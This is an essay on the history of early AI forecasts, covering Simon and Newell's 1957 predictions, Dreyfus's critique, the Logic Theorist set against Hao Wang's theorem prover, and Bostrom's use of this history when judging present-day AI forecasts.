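Dreyfus began his attack two years before the deadline. He taught philosophy at MIT, and according to Brey (2001), RAND hired him as a consultant through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there. In his paper, Dreyfus quotes all four forecasts and hopes that AI researchers will meet in November 1967 to compare them with reality.

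Dreyfus thought the outcome was already visible. He saw an early success followed by unexpected difficulties in each branch of AI. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960, and he wrote that there was still no program that could play "even amateur chess". He also found a shorter-term forecast that had already failed. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program for proving geometry theorems, expected machines to prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years.

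Dreyfus also accused Newell, Shaw and Simon of keeping quiet about their program's defeats, and Simon of then suggesting, in a 1962 article, that the chess forecast was almost fulfilled. He argued that the difficulties were a matter of principle, because some kinds of intelligent activity, including chess, depended on human ways of processing information that no digital computer could reproduce.

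Papert refuted the charge of concealment. Simon's article described rules that people could follow to find checkmating combinations, not a chess-playing computer. Only four months later, Newell, Shaw and Simon called the play of existing programs mediocre in a paper that Dreyfus himself had quoted.

Papert also arranged for Dreyfus to play Greenblatt's program in 1967, and Dreyfus lost badly. The SIGART newsletter printed the game with his remark about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. The remark does read that way on its own, but he had also written that computers were near the limit of what they could do, and his loss to a program two years later was evidence against that. The game did not support Simon's forecast, which was about the world champion.

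Muehlhauser (2016), reviewing early predictions about AI, judged that Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. He also argued that by "digital computer" Dreyfus meant one programmed with those methods. That reading is generous. If Dreyfus meant digital computers in general, Deep Blue proved him wrong about chess. Dreyfus was more accurate than Simon and Newell about what computers would be able to do by 1967, but he was wrong about what they would eventually do.

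### "Any work that a man can do"

Meanwhile, Simon had made an even broader forecast. "Technologically", he wrote, machines would "be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser dates this forecast to 1960, though it is also cited with the date of Simon's later book *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965).

The sentence comes from a discussion of the jobs people would have in twenty years. Simon based his answer on the economic principle of comparative advantage, by which people and machines each do the work at which they are relatively most productive. He expected people to keep jobs in rough and irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, along with some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services.

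Muehlhauser thinks this context makes it less clear that Simon was forecasting machines with general human ability. But comparative advantage does not require people to be better than machines at anything. If a machine is ten times as productive as a person at one job and twice as productive at another, it may still be more efficient to give the person the second job. The context shows that Simon did not expect machines to take all the work, but it does not weaken his claim about what they would be able to do.

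That claim failed. In *Computer intelligence* (1983), Staples reported a talk in which Simon said that looking around a room and counting the people in it was at or beyond the frontier of robotics. But Simon had been right about which work would be hardest to automate. He said in the same talk that one of the big lessons of AI was that a college professor is much easier to automate than a bulldozer operator.

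### Simon's defence

In 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, emailed Simon to ask where he had published the chess forecast. Simon replied with the reference and added that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). He said he would make them again in the same position, for the same reasons, and joked that "some people never seem to learn".

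Simon had explained himself more fully to Stewart in 1994. He said that three of the four forecasts had come true within the ten years, though one might quibble about the word "most" in the psychology forecast. He did not name the theorem he had in mind. On chess he admitted to being wrong "by a factor of four", since it would take forty years rather than ten. Deep Blue won in 1997. His excuse was that he had expected such an exciting field to attract far more work on computer chess than it did.

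Simon gave a different defence to Hans Berliner, a strong chess player who later wrote chess programs at Carnegie. Berliner recalls in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* that he laughed at the original forecast because he saw nothing in Newell, Shaw and Simon's program that resembled master-level play. When he raised the forecast with Simon years later, Simon replied that such predictions are necessary in science because they motivate researchers to pursue important goals.

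The record does not support the claim that three forecasts came true on time. The word "most" was essential to the psychology forecast, and the music passed only an easier test than the one Simon had announced. Simon defended the forecasts to Berliner as useful, which they could have been even if all four were wrong. But this defence is hard to reconcile with his excuse about chess. If the chess forecast was meant to get people to work on computer chess, then by Simon's own account it had not done so.

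## Why the early results did not extend, and Bostrom's use of them

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asks what would happen if machines became far more intelligent than people. In the first chapter, he reviews the history of AI and answers readers who take the field's missed forecasts as a reason to dismiss the question.

### Bostrom's account

"Seasons of hope and despair" describes alternating periods of high expectations and disappointment. The first hopeful period began with the Dartmouth workshop in 1956. Sceptics often claimed that no machine could do some particular thing, and researchers replied by building a small system that did it in a "microworld", a limited domain with most of the difficulties removed. LT is Bostrom's first example. He writes that it proved most of the theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia* and found one proof "much more elegant than the original", refuting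 the idea that machines could only deal with numbers. He adds that GPS "could in principle solve a wide range of formally specified problems". His later examples include programs for first-year calculus, the robot Shakey, and SHRDLU, which followed instructions in English about a simulated world of blocks.

The methods behind these systems were often hard to extend to other kinds of problem or to harder problems of the same kind. By the mid-1970s researchers were increasingly aware of this. Many projects could never deliver the promised results, and in Bostrom's account this led to the first "AI winter", in which funding fell, scepticism grew and AI went out of fashion.

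This summary of LT and GPS is fair but very short. The words "in principle" are an important qualification, because GPS could start on a new task only after a person had worked out how to describe it.

Bostrom observes that people have often expected human-level machines in about twenty years, and that the expected date has moved back by a year every year. He suggests that twenty years is near enough to attract attention but far enough away that unknown breakthroughs could happen first, and that the forecaster's career may be over by then. Simon's 1957 forecasts, which the main text does not mention, allowed only ten years. Bostrom notes that most technologies that will have a big impact within five or ten years are already in limited use. In 1957, no chess program or theorem prover had got beyond demonstrations.

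Bostrom writes that it "does not follow" from the missed forecasts "that AI is impossible or will never be developed". He attributes the slow progress to technical difficulties that were greater than the pioneers had foreseen, but this leaves open how great they are and how far away human-level machines remain.

Bostrom is more critical of the pioneers for ignoring danger. They believed that machines would soon match people, yet most of them did not consider that machines might then overtake people, or that their work might involve any risk. Bostrom himself quotes one exception, the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be humanity's last necessary invention, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Muehlhauser quotes two more, but they do little to weaken Bostrom's criticism. Marvin Minsky said in 1961 that machines might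 surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", but he was expressing optimism. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked in 1963 what people would do if machines became smarter and started to take over, but he dismissed the question as one for the distant future.

### Combinatorial explosion

Bostrom's main technical explanation is the "combinatorial explosion", the exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a solution gets longer. In his example, a program searches for a proof by trying every possible sequence in a system with five axioms and one rule of inference. It can easily check the 5⁵, or 3,125, sequences for a five-line proof, but a fifty-line proof has 5⁵⁰, or about 8.9 × 10³⁴, which is too many for any supercomputer.

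Faster hardware helps only a little. Muehlhauser cites an estimate that the Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704, a 1950s computer. In Bostrom's example, a speed-up of that size adds only about nine lines to the longest proof the program can find in a given time, because 5⁹ is about two million.

LT, however, did not try every sequence. Newell, Shaw and Simon had designed it around heuristic search, and GPS had a planning method. Their heuristics reduced the combinatorial explosion but did not remove it. Yet Bostrom lists heuristic search and planning among the capabilities that early systems lacked or had only in poor form.

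LT's own results show how much of it remained. Newell, Shaw and Simon measured effort in primitives, LT's basic operations, each of which took the JOHNNIAC about 30 milliseconds:

| | Primitives | Time on the JOHNNIAC |
|---|---|---|
| One-step proofs | 500 to 1,500 | 15 to 45 seconds |
| Two-step proofs | 3,000 to 50,000 | 1½ to 25 minutes |
| Costliest proof | 89,000 | about 45 minutes |
| Estimated limit for twelve unproved theorems | 1,000,000 | over 8 hours |

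The easiest two-step proof took six times as much effort as the easiest one-step proof, and the hardest two-step proof took thirty-three times as much as the hardest one-step proof. Newell, Shaw and Simon believed that LT's methods could not prove two of the fourteen unproved theorems. To prove the other twelve, LT would have had to run for up to a working day on a single theorem from the opening pages of a logic book.

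In February 1957, nine months before Simon's forecasts, they wrote that good heuristics improve performance by orders of magnitude but always reach a "plateau" that only quite different heuristics can get past. They expected the new heuristics to bring equally large gains, which may be why they could describe LT's limits in February and still forecast a computer world chess champion in November. But they had no evidence of how soon anyone would find those heuristics.

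### Hao Wang's program

LT's theorems were also easier to prove than they looked. In the summer of 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote three programs for an IBM 704, which he described in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Wang 1960). One proved all of the more than 200 theorems in the first five chapters of *Principia* in about 37 minutes. The computer spent most of that time reading input and printing, and less than three minutes on the proofs.

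Wang's program, like LT, worked backwards from the theorem, but without guessing. Each line of its proofs has two lists of formulas separated by an arrow (⇒). A line holds if at least one formula on the left is false or at least one on the right is true. The program finds the leftmost connective and removes it by a fixed rule. To remove a "not", for example, it moves the formula to the other side. An "or" on the right becomes two separate formulas, while an "or" on the left splits the line into two that must both hold. When no connectives remain, a line holds only if some letter appears on both sides.

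For theorem 2.45, ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p, the program works as follows:

1. ¬(p ∨ q) ⇒ ¬p
2. ⇒ ¬p, p ∨ q
3. p ⇒ p ∨ q
4. p ⇒ p, q

The letter p is now on both sides, so the theorem holds. Every step removes a connective, so Wang's program always finishes, either with a proof or with a counterexample. It took about three seconds on this theorem, while LT took twelve minutes. It proved theorem 2.31 in about six seconds, while LT had stopped without a proof after 23 minutes. It proved all 52 of LT's test theorems in less than five minutes.

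The two programs ran on different computers, so the times are not strictly comparable. But a faster computer would not have let LT prove 2.13, whereas Wang's method is certain to prove any theorem of propositional logic.

Wang went on to the next five chapters of *Principia*, whose theorems also use "all" and "some". No mechanical method can decide every question in this larger logic, but Wang found to his surprise that all the theorems in these chapters belonged to a small part of it that a simple method can decide. His unfinished program proved about 85 per cent of them in an hour. A machine needed very little intelligence to prove these theorems, although they had looked like a test of intelligence because people found them hard.

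Bostrom quotes Newell, Shaw and Simon, who wrote in the late 1950s that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". But it turned out that a special-purpose algorithm on fast hardware could play superb chess without being able to do anything else.

Wang thought the comparison revealed "a fundamental inadequacy" in LT's approach. He also objected that Newell, Shaw and Simon had made heuristics look good by comparing them with a particularly inefficient algorithm, the British Museum procedure. He was right about that, since far better algorithms were possible.

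The usual reply is that Wang and the designers of LT had different goals. Pratt argues that Newell and Simon were studying how people solve such problems, so a critic would have to show that people do not reason heuristically, or that they use different heuristics from LT's. According to Cordeschi's *AI Turns Fifty* (2007), Simon himself distinguished in 1961 between building machines that imitate people only when that is the most efficient method and imitating the mind in order to understand it. The computer scientist Anthony Oettinger had made much the same distinction at a symposium in March 1955, before LT existed, so Simon did not invent it to answer Wang.

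The reply is a good defence of LT as psychology, but it does not support the forecasts, which were mostly about what computers would be able to do by any method. If a plain algorithm could do LT's work in seconds, LT's success was weak evidence that heuristics would soon do much harder things.

Wang's approach had limits too. Shannon pointed out in 1963 that many problems have no suitable decision procedure, and that finding one requires a deep understanding of the problem. Another of Wang's programs generated about 14,000 propositions an hour and was meant to keep only the interesting theorems. Wang found the result disappointing, because the program's rules for recognising trivial theorems were too crude and it kept about a thousand. Simon had forecast that a computer would discover an important theorem, but neither program could identify which theorems were important.

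### Who shared the optimism

LT and GPS made their designers more confident. Simon used LT as evidence in his 1957 address, and two years of work on GPS did not make him more cautious. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), quotes him as writing in 1960 that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation in "much less than 25 years". Simon also expected machines to match the brain's problem-solving and information-handling abilities within a decade.

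It is much harder to show that the programs made other researchers optimistic. The forecast that ten people would make "a significant advance" in one summer at Dartmouth appeared in a proposal dated 31 August 1955, more than three months before Simon first simulated LT by hand. The program got a cool response at the workshop. Wang had begun speculating about machine proofs in 1953 and thought little of LT, yet he too expected machines to prove difficult new theorems "in the not too remote future". Good predicted in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take about twenty years, to within a factor of one and a half, and in 1962 he supported a date of 1978 by reasoning about the brains of lizards and babies. Minsky mentioned Simon in 1961, but as someone who shared his optimism rather than as the reason for it.

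At a panel discussion in 1961, John McCarthy told John Pierce, the director of research at Bell Labs, that his picture of computers was out of date. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". Minsky then said that an IBM 704 with more memory could possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. He also offered bets on what the machine would eventually read, and Pierce asked whether he would live long enough to see them settled.

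*Computers and Thought*, a 1963 collection edited by Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, included papers on both LT and GPS. Feigenbaum had been Simon's student and might have been expected to share his confidence, but he and Feldman placed existing programs at the low end of a scale of intelligence. They saw no reason why machines should not eventually reach the human level, though unlike Simon they gave no date.

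Nobody knows how common Simon's view was. The earliest survey Muehlhauser found dates from 1972, five years after Simon's deadline. Of the 67 British and American computer scientists surveyed, 27 per cent expected human-level machines within twenty years and 42 per cent thought they would take more than fifty.

The funders had other reasons to pay for AI. In the 1960s most of the money came from ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and most of that went to MIT and Stanford. Newell and Simon's own university at first received much less, which would be odd if their programs had persuaded the agency to fund AI. Haigh describes a funding system that ran on personal connections, without competitive review. In 1960 J. C. R. Licklider, who later became the first head of ARPA's computing office, cited an estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance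 before 1980, and proposed that people and computers work together in the meantime.

The best-known press hype came much later, in a 1970 *Life* magazine article about a different project, Shakey. The article attributed to Minsky a prediction that a machine would have average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article has enough other errors to make his denial believable. Drew McDermott's complaint about the name "General Problem Solver" suggests that GPS also caused some excitement, but he did not measure how much.

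LT and GPS therefore gave optimists something to point to, but there is little evidence that they created the wider optimism.

### The funding cuts of the 1970s

Disappointment with AI was only part of the reason for the cuts. American funding for machine translation had already largely stopped after a critical official report in 1966. In Britain, the Science Research Council commissioned James Lighthill's hostile 1973 report to justify withdrawing support from one laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. In the same year, Congress barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose, out of concern during the Vietnam War about military influence on universities. The ban also affected other sciences.

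Haigh doubts that there was a general AI winter in the 1970s. Membership of SIGART, the main American society for AI at the time, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Membership measures interest rather than funding, and Haigh accepts that the leading laboratories may have suffered. The increase is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's statement that AI "fell out of fashion", but it is compatible with his point that researchers had found the problems harder than they expected.

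### From past forecasts to present ones

People who doubt current forecasts about AI often appeal to the early ones. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In the 1950s and 1960s, leading researchers expected machines to match people within a few decades.
2. They were badly wrong.
3. They were wrong because they assumed that success on small problems would soon lead to success on hard ones.
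4. Today's forecasters rely on the same kind of evidence.
5. Therefore today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well.

Some leading researchers clearly did expect this, and the dates they predicted passed without it happening. But they may not have been typical. Muehlhauser found that most early publications on AI contained nothing about how long it would take, and he suggests that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. Only five of the 65 published forecasts in the collection he examined came from the earliest AI scientists. A few famous failures are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often experts in general are wrong.

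The explanation of their mistake is better supported. LT's plateau and Wang's program both show that success on a small problem may reveal little about a larger one. By 1982 *Fortune* magazine was calling this mistake the "first-step fallacy".

The argument depends most on the fourth premise. If current systems provide a different kind of evidence, the history is mainly a reason to distrust researchers' confidence and to judge a forecast by what the systems can do.

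Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that AI may take longer than forecasters expect, which Bostrom accepted. He wrote that AI researchers had typically underestimated the difficulty of real-world tasks, but also that people who said machines would "never" do something had repeatedly been wrong. In the surveys he reports, experts gave a 50 per cent chance by 2040, and a 90 per cent chance by 2075, of machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Bostrom thought the experts had assigned too little probability to later dates, but he also took seriously the possibility of such machines arriving much sooner.

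### The comparison with current AI

A. Michael Noll, who worked at Bell Labs in the 1960s, makes the simplest form of the comparison in *The AI Balloon* (2025). He writes that there is nothing new about AI, advises readers to keep their money in their pockets, and warns that balloons "ultimately pop". This is partly investment advice, and investors can lose money on a technology that works. He has a point that the ideas are old, since simple neural networks date from the late 1950s. But an idea's age is a poor guide to what it can do, because an old idea can produce new abilities when it has far more data and computing power.

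Haigh writes in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) that the main theme of AI's long history was disappointment, because methods that impressed on "toy lab problems" failed to scale up. That describes LT and GPS well, but it no longer describes AI in mathematics, where systems have moved on from textbook exercises to problems mathematicians had not solved. Newell also had to define the objects, operators and differences before GPS could start on a new task, whereas a language model does not need a person to do this.

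Another of Haigh's complaints has held up better. He argues that calling language models "artificial intelligence" leads customers to expect abilities that the models lack. McDermott said much the same about the name of GPS, but GPS had no customers. Haigh thinks early AI depended so heavily on a few government sponsors partly because it produced nothing with clear commercial potential, and researchers had to persuade those sponsors that a spectacular success was near. Companies that sell AI today also have a reason to exaggerate, but their customers can try the product.

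LT's test is still a useful warning about impressive results, because its designers supplied the earlier theorems and the problems turned out to have an easy mechanical solution. That objection does not apply to modern results on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. But mathematics is still unusually well structured, and a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Simon and Newell told their audience in 1957 that most of an executive's problems are not well structured. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence about work in which people cannot agree on what a good answer would be.
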